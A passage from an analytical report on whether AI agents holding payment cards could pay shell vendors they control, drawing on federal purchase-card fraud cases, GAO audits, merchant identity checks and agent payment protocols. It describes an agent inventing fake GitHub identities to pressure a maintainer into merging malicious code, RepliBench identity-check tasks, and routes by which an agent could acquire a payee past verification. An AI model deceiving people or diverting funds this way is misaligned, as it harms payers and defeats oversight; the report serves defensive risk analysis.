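The same weakness affects cards that an agent issues for each vendor. Meow's *AI Credit Cards Explained* recommends a dedicated card for each supplier to prevent a common fraud in which somebody changes the supplier's bank details partway through a billing cycle. The advice is sound, since a card payment doesn't use the bank details on the invoice. But an agent that both picks the vendor and issues the card can issue one for Harbor Cloud Tools.

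When a person names the permitted merchants in advance, a shell vendor has to get onto the approved list, which is harder. The strictest version of this control may not be available to a payer. Stripe's built-in control by merchant identification number, rather than by category or country, is in private preview, so a business has to request access. Until it gets access, it has to rely on the weaker check against the merchant's name.

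A single-use card stops a merchant from charging again, which protects against forgotten subscriptions and stolen card numbers. It also stops a shell vendor from continuing to bill after the payer has shut down the agent. It doesn't prevent the one charge it allows from being fraudulent. If the agent can get a new card for each purchase, twenty single-use cards allow as much spending as one reusable card charged twenty times, and the payer has to look for a pattern across twenty card numbers.

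Human approval is the only one of these controls that could take the use into account, because a person can ask what the purchase is for. *Concordat* includes an approval step that the model can request but only the approver can decide. If the approver sees only a name, a price and the agent's own explanation, a $499 backup tool from Harbor Cloud Tools will probably pass. To stop it, the approver would need to check something that the agent didn't supply, such as whether anyone at the company had asked for backup software or whether the vendor had other customers.

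If 1,000 agents each make ten purchases a month and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. A minute is also not enough to find out who owns a vendor. Payers will want to approve fewer purchases, and sellers are preparing for that. Stripe, for example, plans to let users of its Link wallet set spending limits and choose when an agent may buy without asking.

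## Cardholders who paid themselves, and what government audits found

Anyone planning to give payment cards to a thousand AI agents can learn from the US government, which has been giving them to employees since the late 1980s. The number of purchase card accounts peaked in 2000 at more than 670,000. Government auditors have tested how often anyone checked the purchases, and prosecutors have handled cases of cardholders who paid themselves.

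### The federal purchase card

The cards are mainly meant to cut paperwork. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages the programme, estimates that they save about $1.7 billion a year. That figure comes from *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In 1994 Congress created the micro-purchase threshold, below which an employee can buy something without collecting competing quotes if the price seems reasonable. The threshold rose from $2,500 to $3,000 in September 2006 and to $3,500 in October 2015. By 2020 the Interior Department's limit for a single card purchase was $10,000. Card spending grew from $527 million in fiscal 1993 to $19.5 billion in fiscal 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. In fiscal 2014, micro-purchases made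 up 95% of card transactions and about half of the money spent.

Competing quotes offer some protection against self-dealing because they make the buyer look at other sellers, but they are easy to rig. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) describes a cardholder at the Department of Homeland Security who bought three computers for more than $8,000. The colleague who wanted the computers had already chosen the seller, so the cardholder asked that colleague for two higher quotes from other sellers.

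Several people are supposed to check a federal card purchase. According to GAO's *Audit Guide* (2003), the agency first authorises the cardholder in writing and sets that person's limits. The cardholder receives a statement of all charges for each billing period. An approving official reviews the statement and is responsible for making sure the purchases were for official use. A billing office pays the bank. A programme coordinator arranges training, keeps a list of cardholders and approving officials, and reviews the programme every year.

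The approving official usually sees a charge only after the merchant has been paid, so this review can end a scheme but seldom stops its first payment. It also takes many people. GAO's *Purchase Cards*, from 2006, recommends no more than seven cardholders per approving official. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 agents would need 143 approvers. At the time, one person at the Coast Guard administered and oversaw $227 million of card spending a year.

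The banks that issue the cards record every transaction, and agencies and auditors can search those records. But the records often don't show what the cardholder bought. When GAO wanted to test whether agencies still had the cameras and laptops they had paid for, it couldn't draw a random sample, because the bank data didn't reliably identify such items. The missing detail has to come from requests, invoices and receipts, which the cardholder often provides.

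### How cardholders paid themselves

The simplest case is that of the Virginia cooperative's secretary, though she didn't work for the government. Her job gave her control of several company cards, according to FFXnow's *Woman pleads guilty to defrauding Herndon farm cooperative* (2025). She made 506 charges over six and a half years, roughly one every five days, averaging about $1,090 each.

The control described in the court record is the card statement, and her false travel names were not caught there because booking travel was part of her job. Neither the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, nor FFXnow explains how the cooperative discovered the fraud. Her plea agreement requires her to repay the full $550,000.

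An IT employee at the Interior Department's US Geological Survey did something similar for more than twice as long. Between 2008 and 2023 he used his government card to take $1,122,009. He opened three PayPal accounts for made-up IT vendors, which he called Chiphead Solutions, Amazon Resale and Oracle Outlet (The Washington Times, 2025). He moved more than $1 million through those accounts to his own bank accounts. He also charged more than $120,000 of personal expenses, including $1,960.30 for leather seats for his truck and $590 for Disney toys.

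He had to document his purchases, so he submitted altered receipts and fictitious invoices for IT equipment and services. This worked for about 15 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Former Federal Employee Sentenced To 41 Months In Prison After Pleading Guilty* (2025). Someone reading an invoice from Chiphead Solutions could confirm that the amount matched the charge, but would have had to look for the equipment to learn that the invoice was false.

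The Interior Department caught him during a routine search for card misuse, and prosecutors announced his sentence in early December 2025. Neither account of the case identifies the card charges that first looked suspicious. They may well have been the toys and car parts, since a toy shop is easy to recognize in card data, whereas Oracle Outlet looked like a vendor an IT worker would use.

The Forest Service case didn't require a merchant account. Federal cardholders can receive convenience checks, paper checks drawn on the card account for sellers that don't take cards. Between October 2000 and September 2006, a Forest Service employee who bought goods for the agency wrote about 180 of them to a live-in boyfriend, with whom the employee shared a bank account. The checks took $642,000 from the national fire suppression budget, and the money went to gambling, car and mortgage payments, dinners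 and shopping.

A convenience check can't exceed the cardholder's single-purchase limit. That kept each check fairly small, at an average of nearly $3,600, but didn't restrict who could be paid. The cardholder was also a coordinator of the agency's purchase card programme, responsible for helping to oversee other cardholders. GAO doesn't explain how an approving official could miss 180 checks to one person. The scheme ended when a whistleblower contacted the inspector general. The cardholder received 21 months in prison and had to repay the money.

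The closest federal parallel to the Square case comes from the Defense Language Institute, a military language school in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zelene Charles* (2024) sets out the charges. A supply supervisor opened ten Square accounts with different email addresses and gave them at least 78 business names. Between December 2016 and April 2020, she ran about 185 purchases totaling $624,250 through them. One was a $9,942 order for 250 MacBook cases, according to Monterey County Now's *House of Laptops*.

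The institute had separate cardholders and approving officials. But the supervisor was an alternate approving official for the people who worked under her, which gave her access to their card numbers, and she charged their cards instead of her own. She wrote the purchase requests and the invoices, and told her subordinates to keep copies for the records. She also oversaw the IT section's warehouse, where the goods should have arrived. Officially, several people took part in each purchase, but she controlled what all of them saw. Monterey County Now later reported that prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison and she received 10.

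In a separate complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice accused an employee at West Point, the army's officer academy, of a similar but larger scheme. It alleged that she acted as both requesting and approving official, and used her own card and those of unwitting subordinates to pay $2.9 million to a business she ran from a rented mailbox, supposedly for instructors and training materials.

| Payer | Payments | Average payment | Taken per month | What ended it |
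|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm cooperative | 506 charges | $1,090 | $7,000 | Not reported |
| Geological Survey | Hundreds of charges | Not reported | $6,200 | Routine search of card data |
| Forest Service | About 180 checks | $3,600 | $9,000 | Whistleblower |
| Defense Language Institute | About 185 charges | $3,400 | $15,600 | Not reported |

The lowest monthly amounts are close to the ACFE's typical $6,400 for billing schemes. A limit of $5,000 per purchase wouldn't have blocked the average payment in any case where that average is known. A low monthly limit would have helped more, unless the cardholders' real work required a high one.

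These cases show how little a scheme needs, but they cover only people who got caught, so they can't show how many others there are. The Language Institute case is probably the most useful warning about AI agents, because a company that lets one agent request a purchase, pay for it, file the invoice and record the delivery has given it all the powers the supervisor had.

Another federal fraud took place at the Western Area Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams. A subcontractor in its Colorado warehouse got friends and relatives to set up shell companies, which billed the agency for goods it never received. The agency lost $879,392, and he received $652,292 of that. The agency noticed the fraud itself and reported it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Montrose Man Sentenced to Federal Prison for Role in Kickback Scheme* (2022) describes invoices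 but doesn't mention purchase cards, so the fraud may not have involved them. The case is still relevant because a payer would normally check with the warehouse to confirm a delivery, and the organiser worked there.

### The 2008 audit

Prosecutions don't show how often controls fail, a question that GAO's 2008 audit partly addressed. The auditors obtained transaction data from the five banks that then issued federal purchase cards and drew two random samples of purchases made between July 2005 and June 2006. The first was drawn from all purchases over $50, which totaled almost $14 billion. The second was drawn only from purchases over $2,500, the micro-purchase threshold at the time.

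For each purchase, GAO asked the agency to prove that it had been properly authorised and that somebody other than the cardholder had received it. As proof of receipt, GAO accepted any signature or initials other than the cardholder's on an invoice, packing slip or other shipping document. The agencies still failed often, as the estimates below show, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Missing evidence | All purchases over $50 | Purchases over $2,500 |
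|---|---|---|
| Proper authorisation | 15% (8–23%) | 35% (26–45%) |
| Independent receipt | 34% (25–44%) | 30% (21–39%) |
| One or both | 41% (31–51%) | 48% (38–58%) |

Larger purchases failed the authorisation test more often partly because, above $2,500, GAO also wanted evidence of competing quotes or a reason for not having them. The receipt results were close, so size seems to have made little difference to them. Those results matter most to a payer worried about shell vendors. In about a third of cases, the agency couldn't show that anyone except the cardholder had seen what it paid for.

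A purchase failed if the cardholder had lost the packing slip or if the agency had never required a signature, so the 41% is not a fraud rate. GAO said it had not designed the work to measure the extent of fraud and could not determine it.

GAO also tried to trace 1,058 items that cardholders had bought, such as computers, cameras and iPods. Agencies couldn't account for 458 of them, which had cost more than $1.8 million. The auditors didn't choose the items at random, so the proportion doesn't apply to federal property in general. One Navy cardholder bought 19 items for $2,200, and the Navy could find only one of them, a printer.

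In a smaller case, a postmaster used his government card to buy just over $1,100 in subscriptions to two internet dating services. His approving official didn't notice, even though those were the only charges on his statements for the period GAO examined.

### The 2017 audit, and what the two support together

A later GAO audit covered only fiscal 2014 purchases of up to $3,000. Between the audits, Congress had passed a law in 2012 to tighten card controls, and GSA had developed new training and monitoring tools. The auditors sampled 300 of more than 17 million purchases, 100 from the Defense Department, 100 from the Department of Veterans Affairs and 100 from other agencies. They tested three elements of the approval process and estimated that 22% of purchases lacked complete documentation.

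Government auditors found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent purchases in the sample. They also searched the data for high-risk purchases in selected categories, followed these up, and found none that were improper. In response to the audit, GSA reminded agencies to keep proper records.

Some of the fall from 41% to 22% was probably real improvement, but the audits applied different tests to different populations, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The 2008 report warned against reading too much into comparisons with earlier audits, some of which had found much higher failure rates, such as 87% for independent receipt at one Army location.

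The 2017 result is good evidence against widespread fraud but weak evidence against rare, persistent schemes. If one small purchase in twenty had been fraudulent, a sample of 300 would have contained about 15, and careful auditors should have noticed some of them. The cooperative's secretary made about 77 charges a year. If 100 federal employees had been doing the same, they would have made about 7,700 of the 17 million purchases, and there would have been about an 87% chance that a random sample of 300 included none of them.

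Document checks are better at finding carelessness than careful fraud, so auditors could have passed a fraudulent purchase even when they sampled it. The Geological Survey employee and the Language Institute supervisor both produced false invoices, so their files may have been more complete than those of an honest clerk who forgot to keep a receipt.

The Geological Survey scheme was running throughout fiscal 2014. GAO had left the Interior Department out of its government-wide estimate because the department's rules were different. Interior gave cardholders blanket authority for most micro-purchases and didn't require them to document a request or prior approval. GAO warned that this could increase the risk of fraud and recommended a change, but Interior only partly agreed. Prior approval might have stopped the employee, but he had forged invoices for 15 years and could perhaps have forged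 requests too.

Together, the audits suggest that most small federal purchases were probably honest, though for a large minority the agency couldn't prove it. They don't show whether many or few cardholders pay themselves. They do bear on the fourth premise of the argument about agents, that nobody else reliably checks whether a purchase was real. In 2005–06 the government had rules, training and approving officials, but for about a third of purchases it still had no evidence that a second person had received the goods.

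### Why GSA treats payment processors as high-risk

GSA's *Third Party Payment Processors* (October 2021) classes purchases through firms such as Square and PayPal as high-risk, especially when the merchant is unknown or unusual, and tells agencies to always consider another way of paying.

1. The cardholder may have to open an account and accept the processor's commercial terms, which federal employees can't do without legal approval.
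2. Some processors ask for a bank account number once spending passes a certain amount. Government cards have no such account behind them, so the purchase can stall.
3. In a dispute, the processor stands between the bank and the merchant and may apply its own rules.
4. The processor may cut the merchant's name short, which makes charges harder to reconcile and oversee.
5. The processor often passes on less detail about the sale. The cardholder may get only the merchant's name and the amount.

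The accounts, bank details and disputes are mostly problems for honest employees making purchases, but the shortened names and missing detail also help dishonest ones. GSA doesn't mention that a cardholder might own the account receiving the payment, although the Language Institute scheme had ended the year before and the Geological Survey scheme was still going.

GSA's guidance says that paying through a processor can be safe if the merchant is well known or if there is a history of purchases from it. This exception would help somebody like the Geological Survey employee, because a fake vendor that has been billing for years has a long purchase history and no complaints from the buyer.

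GSA didn't ban these payments but asked each agency to write its own rules on when to allow them, and to have cardholders document that they had considered other vendors and payment methods. A ban would have been hard to justify. Many small businesses take cards this way because it's cheaper than opening their own merchant account with a bank, so most charges through Square or PayPal are presumably ordinary purchases. A company could similarly send such charges on an AI agent's card to a person for review, though it would miss some because a facilitator's name doesn't always appear on the charge.

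### The record since 2020

By the 2020s, agencies had software that could search every transaction and flag suspicious ones, which many sellers of agent cards also offer. At the Bureau of Indian Education, which funds schools for Native American students and runs some of them, nobody followed up on the results.

GAO's *Bureau of Indian Education*, published in 2024, covers about $16 million of pandemic relief money that the bureau's own schools spent on purchase cards between March 2020 and August 2022. The Interior Department's IntelliLink program flagged 2,404 of the 9,448 purchases as having an elevated risk of fraud or misuse, and those 2,404 were worth about $7 million.

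The most common reason for a flag was a possible split purchase, meaning several purchases from one merchant within a few days that together exceed the $10,000 limit. A flag is far from proof of fraud, since a school that ordered laptops for two groups of pupils in the same week could have triggered one. Gift card purchases were also flagged, and these are harder to explain, though some may be legitimate.

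The bureau couldn't show that it had reviewed any of the flagged purchases. Interior's policy required staff to use IntelliLink, but until April 2023 they instead did monthly spot checks with a budgeting system, picking purchases by hand without written criteria. Staff told GAO that they hadn't had enough training, and the department's card office replied that training had been available. The same department did, however, catch the Geological Survey employee through a data search.

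GAO repeated the finding in testimony to Congress in February 2025. HYGO News reported that the suspicious purchases raised at the hearing included payments through PayPal and Venmo and $2,000 of gift cards from electronics stores. The outlet also reported that nobody ever investigated the flagged purchases, but GAO found only that the bureau provided no evidence of having done so. The Geological Survey employee paid himself through PayPal, but the flagged PayPal payments could equally have gone to a local tradesman, and nobody can tell without a review.

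That same month, an executive order from the Trump administration froze federal employees' cards for 30 days, with exceptions for disaster relief and other critical services, and several agencies cut the limit on many cards to $1. A $1 limit stops self-dealing almost completely, but it also stops the work the card was for. The exceptions are also a weakness, because a freeze would probably exempt spending like the firefighting budget that the Forest Service cardholder stole from.

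In November 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that in 2024 the department had more than 263,000 active card accounts for people who had probably left, according to The Washington Times. About 8,000 more accounts had Social Security numbers that matched no current or former employee. Both groups were probably travel card accounts, since the Defense audit listed for that month in GSA's *Audit Repository* covers the travel card programme.

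Companies with AI agents should be able to avoid forgotten accounts more easily than the Defense Department did, because software can close an agent's card as soon as the job ends. They will have to set that up in advance, though.

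## Merchant accounts: who can open one and what software can do

The Virginia secretary, the Geological Survey employee and the Language Institute supervisor all took card payments through accounts at Square or PayPal. Sign-up didn't stop them, and there was little reason it would have, since each was a real person with a real bank account. An AI agent has no date of birth, Social Security number or driving licence. The argument's second premise, that a spender can obtain or control a payee the card will pay, therefore looks much weaker for agents than for employees. How much weaker depends on what account providers ask for and whether a human will supply it.

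### What a payment facilitator asks of a new merchant

Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* describes the checks on merchants that sign up through a platform, such as an online marketplace. The platform collects the merchant's details and passes them to Stripe. For a US company, the details might include the business's name, address and tax number, the name and date of birth of the person opening the account, and the names and email addresses of the owners. Stripe's *Required verification information* lists other items that can be required, including a merchant category code, a website, a product description, a support phone number and a bank account for payouts.

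Stripe sorts the people behind a company into roles. The representative creates and maintains the account, an executive has significant control over the company, and an owner holds a significant share of it, which Stripe says often means 25% or more. In a one-person business, the same person fills every role.

Only a human can fill these roles, and the list does not cover who will hold the password. An agent that runs a merchant's account day to day could therefore control the payee without appearing on the application.

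Stripe first tries to confirm the details the applicant typed. If that isn't enough, it may ask for a scan of a government identity document, a proof of address or both. So for some accounts, it confirms that a person with those details exists without confirming that the applicant is that person.

Under Stripe's *2024 updates to US verification requirements FAQ*, a US representative gives the last four digits of a Social Security number at sign-up, and all nine if those four fail verification. Owners don't have to give any digits until the account's payments exceed $500,000. Representatives who live outside the US must provide a national ID number or an identity document from the start, while owners who live outside the US must do so only after $500,000 in payments.

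A shell vendor that took $1,000 a month from one agent would need almost 42 years to reach that threshold. The Language Institute supervisor's ten Square accounts averaged about $62,000 each. The representative has already given some identification, so the gap left by the late check mostly concerns owners in the background, such as the New Zealand employee whose wife administered the vendors for him.

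A platform can let merchants start sooner by collecting only the information Stripe needs at first. Collecting everything at the start is safer, because an applicant who refuses to give information stands out before taking any payments. If a merchant misses a later deadline for providing information, Stripe pauses its charges or payouts, or holds its incoming payments in reserve. Stripe also tells platforms to keep watching for fraud after an account passes verification.

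### The rules behind the checks

The central requirement of the US customer identification rule is that a bank's procedures must let it form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) explains that under a separate rule, on customer due diligence, a bank must also identify and verify anyone who owns or controls 25% or more of a company that becomes its customer. If another company owns the customer, the bank traces the ownership up to human beings.

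In February 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, loosened the due diligence rule, which had required banks to identify a company's owners every time it opened an account. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* (2026), banks now have to do so only when the company opens its first account with them and in a few other circumstances, such as when they learn of certain new facts. This shouldn't help a new shell company much, because the bank still has to identify the owners of a new customer.

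*FinCEN Grants Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (Mondaq, 2026) names banks, securities broker-dealers, mutual funds and certain futures firms, but not payment facilitators. A facilitator's checks seem to rest on other duties. Visa requires a facilitator to evaluate the business of every merchant it sponsors, and the facilitator's acquirer is responsible for those merchants. Stripe says that each country sets requirements an account must meet before Stripe can pay it.

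US companies no longer have to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners are, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. The Corporate Transparency Act had required this of most small US companies, but an interim rule exempted them in March 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced a final rule making the exemption permanent in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule took effect on 14 August 2026, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons. Foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report their foreign owners.

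This changes little directly for a payer worried about self-dealing. FinCEN's database was never open to the public, so a company couldn't have searched it to find out who owned Harbor Cloud Tools. Investigators lose more, because once they suspected a shell company, they could have used the database to connect it with an employee or an agent's user. They can still ask the bank who owns the company.

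Rules also differ by country, so how much a facilitator knows about a vendor depends partly on where the vendor is. Stripe's *Upcoming requirements updates* (2026), for example, describes new checks on owners and directors in Europe that follow the UK and Irish regulators' requirements.

### How much of the work software can do

Software can do most of the work of opening a merchant account. Stripe lets a platform send verification details through an API, which also reports what is still missing. Stripe has also written a version of its requirements page for AI agents, on the assumption that the agent has a user, with instructions to ask that user for the country, type of business and other details before fetching the right list of requirements.

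Software can do more of the work of opening a business bank account. Meow says in *How do I open a bank account using an AI agent* (2026) that it was the first platform to let agents open them. Arvanaghi says the agent signs up with a business email address, reads the confirmation code from the inbox, and submits the company's documents and ownership details. The human owner then opens a link, enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Plaid, a separate company, checks these, and the AI provider never receives them. Arvanaghi says this step needs a human "by design, not by limitation".

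By default, the agent can then view the account and prepare payments, which the owner must approve. The owner can also opt in to full autonomy, which lets the agent pay without asking.

A payment card can't pay a bank account directly, so an agent with such an account doesn't yet have a payee for its card. But it has a registered company, a tax number and somewhere to send payouts, which are much of what a facilitator asks for. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* announces that the service can also register the company itself. The feature is aimed partly at people working alone who want a separate company for each new project.

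ANNA Money, a UK provider of business accounts, tested its own sign-up process by having an AI agent register a company and open an account for it. The process included identity verification, according to FF News' *ANNA Money Becomes First UK Financial Institution to Prove LLM/Agent Capability*, and IT Brief UK reports that the agent finished without human input and received a virtual payment card. The test is good evidence that agents can handle the forms, but weak evidence that an agent with nobody behind it could open an account, because ANNA could have supplied whatever details the test needed.

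The most publicised case is an agent named Manfred, built by the ClawBank project. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* recalls reports from May 2026 that Manfred had formed a US company, obtained a tax number, and held an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats this as ClawBank's claim, which seems right. A post under Manfred's name declared, "I do not need permission to exist," but if the bank followed the rules, it presumably needed a human's identity, most likely that of ClawBank's developer.

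Other firms are building accounts for agents. In September 2026, the payments company Ant International introduced an account that an agent can hold. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity, and the business using the agent can intervene.

Delaware may go a step further. Its Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai, a legal AI company, have proposed the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal entity that an AI agent would manage day to day. According to *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), an AIC could hold property and incur debts in its own name. Its single member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell anyone it deals with that it is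 a test entity. The trial would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

Nay argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. If so, forming a company may be easier for an agent than opening a merchant account, for which it needs a human.

### Tests of agents against identity checks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured some of the relevant skills with its benchmark RepliBench. It covers the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help, including getting money. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations.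 By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The 60% is a score across all 11 evaluations, and AISI doesn't report it as the success rate for identity checks. Models did best on the early stages, obtaining computing and money, and worst on copying themselves to new machines and staying there. They were therefore relatively strong in the skills that matter for self-dealing. But AISI simplified the tasks, and it judged in the same report that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, or would try to. Models have improved a lot since then, so today's would probably score higher. The simplification is now the more important limit on what a payer can learn from the benchmark.

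A simulated check tests only what its designers built into it. A real check may compare a number with official records or a live face with a photograph, and making a model more capable doesn't by itself give it an official record or a face to match.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an agent created several fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and used them to press a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer caught the code and refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some safety filters. The incident is better evidence that an agent will sometimes invent people to finish a task than that it could get one of them a merchant account, since the fake accounts were on GitHub, not at a bank.

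### Four ways an agent might have a payee

| How the agent gets the payee | What identity checks do about it |
|---|---|
| It applies in its own name | Block it wherever the account needs a human |
| It uses a real person's identity without consent | Catch some cases |
| It has a willing human partner | Nothing, because the partner is genuine |
| It uses an account that its user already holds | Nothing, because the user has already passed |

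An agent that applies honestly in its own name is the easiest case, because it has no identity number to give and a bank can't form a belief about the true identity of a person who doesn't exist. *How to Count AIs* argues that banks can't simply verify agents the way they verify ordinary companies. It proposes a registry of companies through which agents would act, with each agent presenting a cryptographic credential much as a website does to a browser. PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) reports that Hong Kong is starting to test ways of identifying agents that act for customers. If card issuers received such credentials, they could notice when the agent holding the card and the agent behind the vendor answer to the same company. No party to a card payment routinely checks for this today.

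Document scans and selfies are meant to catch misuse of a real person's identity, but they don't always succeed. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) reports on a security firm's investigation of a market in accounts that had already passed identity checks. That market serves human criminals, and an agent could presumably buy accounts there too.

A willing partner gets past the checks using their real identity. Human schemes have often worked this way. The advertising writer had his girlfriend in accounts, and the warehouse subcontractor in Colorado had friends and relatives who set up companies for him. An agent would have to find a partner and trust them with the money, since the partner is the legal owner and could keep all of it. The arrangement makes more sense when a dishonest human opens the account and then directs an agent, or takes one over, to pay it.

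The last possibility probably takes the least effort, since the merchant account already exists. Suppose an employee uses a personal AI agent for both a day job and a side business, and the agent has the employer's card and the login for the side business's merchant account. The agent could charge the card through that account. A less noticeable version involves only the payer. If a retailer's agent has a company card and runs the retailer's online shop, it could charge the card at the shop. The retailer would get its money back, minus fees, but in an account where the card's limits don't apply.

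Some banks have started to restrict what an agent can do with its user's account. Four of the largest US banks now let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Royal Bank of Canada has blocked third-party personal agents from its online banking because of fraud risks, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). An account can still receive money under these restrictions, since that needs no login, but it is harder for the agent to spend the money afterwards, so the user rather than the agent controls the payee.

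Two industry leaders warned in June, before the bans, that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). An agent using a customer's login may look much like the customer.

### What an account costs

The rough estimate below is for a new US company with its own bank account and is based on published figures. The registration fee is assumed because states charge different amounts, often $50 to $300.

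| Step | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register a limited liability company | About $100 | Varies by state |
| Certified copy of the registration | Up to $10 | Minutes |
| Tax number | Free | 15 minutes |
| Owner's identity check | No separate fee listed | 5 minutes |
| Bank's approval | No separate fee listed | Overnight |

The times for the tax number and the identity check come from Arvanaghi. The overnight approval comes from Meow's *How an Offshore Entity Opens a US Business Account*, a seller's walk-through, so a real application could easily take longer. On these figures, an account costs about $110 and takes about a day to open, and only the five-minute identity check needs a human. Some states also charge a yearly tax, which can exceed the registration fee.

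A merchant often doesn't need a company. Stripe accepts individuals without requiring them to register a business. The advertising writer paid $35 for a trading name and had his bank account within half an hour, so software hasn't made a shell vendor much cheaper to set up.

An agent that could divert $300 a month without anyone noticing would cover the $110 cost of an account in 11 days. Ten accounts would cost about $1,100 and take someone 50 minutes of identity checks. A thousand agents could share one account by all paying the same vendor. The price would therefore deter only very small schemes, and the harder requirement is finding a person whose name can go on the form.

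These costs apply only to payees that need an account, and some newer payment systems for software don't require one.

### Whether a named person is enough

Companies that sell these services have a reasonable answer to the worry about agents, which is that a human or a business is answerable for every account. Meow compares an agent to a contractor with a company card. The business remains the cardholder, and a log records what the agent did, including the prompt behind each action. The same reasoning applies to accounts that receive money. Someone who lends their identity to a shell vendor can go to prison, as several people in the federal cases did, and most people won't take that risk for a share of $1,000 a month.

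Ant covers all losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction. Neither case includes an agent that diverts money on purpose.

The person named on a merchant account matters most after somebody notices the fraud. The Geological Survey employee moved the money to his own bank accounts, which made him easy to identify, but he still took card payments for about 15 years. Identity checks helped show who had committed the fraud but didn't prompt anyone to investigate.

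The person may also know very little about the account. Somebody who lets an agent form a company for each new project, and takes a selfie every time, could soon own eight companies without knowing what some of them sell. If one of those companies billed an employer's card, the owner would be answerable for a fraud that an agent had committed, and might truthfully say they had known nothing about it.

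A facilitator also doesn't ask whether the applicant works for a future customer or runs that customer's agents. The question wouldn't make sense, because a new merchant doesn't know who its customers will be. A payer that wants to know who is behind a vendor has to have someone other than its agent ask the vendor before the first payment.

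## Payment endpoints that need no merchant account

Opening a merchant account requires a person to name on the application, but a payment endpoint (a web address that automatically requests and accepts payment) requires only a wallet address to receive the money. Software can generate a wallet address instantly, for free and without notifying anyone, and whoever holds the matching secret key controls the money.

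Most of these payments use stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer backs with reserves to keep each worth about a dollar. The tokens move on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers keep jointly. The usual stablecoin is USDC, issued by the company Circle.

### One payment over x402

x402 is the most widely used system for paying endpoints. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that engineers set aside in 1997 for online payments that never caught on. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare developed x402 and launched it in May 2025, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. Since July 2026 the x402 Foundation has governed it, as the Linux Foundation (2026) announced. The foundation's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Stripe. The protocol is in its second version, and *SoK*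 (2026), a survey of payment systems for agents, dates the current text to August.

The sample purchase in *x402 Specification v2* is access to market data for one cent.

1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required", with the price, the currency, a wallet address to pay and a short description of the data.
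3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent from its address to the seller's. The authorisation is valid for 65 seconds and contains a random number, so nobody can use it twice. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the time window and whether the details match the server's terms, then simulates the transfer.
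5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server sends the data, with the transaction's reference number.

An x402 facilitator does much less than a payment facilitator such as Square. According to Cloudflare, the x402 facilitator never holds the money, and a seller can do without one. Its checks mostly protect the seller from payments that would fail. They don't cover who owns the seller's address or whether the data is worth anything.

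### L402 and the Machine Payments Protocol

L402 uses the same status code with Lightning, a network for fast Bitcoin payments. The server replies with a token and an invoice. Paying the invoice reveals a secret number, which the agent sends back with the token as proof of payment. Lightning Labs, the company behind L402, explains that the token contains a scrambled form of the same number, so the server can confirm the match by calculation. There is no facilitator, and the server doesn't need to check a payment database. In March, Lightning Labs' *The Future Is Now* (2026) proposed revising L402 to let sellers choose their own token format.

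L402 payments also leave less of a trail, because Bitcoin's public ledger records only the opening and closing of the Lightning channels they pass through, not individual payments.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) standardises the messages between buyer and seller but leaves the means of payment open. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (2026), by Ryan, Moxey and colleagues at Stripe and Tempo Labs, which develops a blockchain for payments, defines the core of the protocol. Stablecoins, cards and Lightning each have a companion document, according to API Evangelist, which dates the first publication to 18 March 2026. MPP is still an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets many internet standards, and the September draft expires in March 2027.

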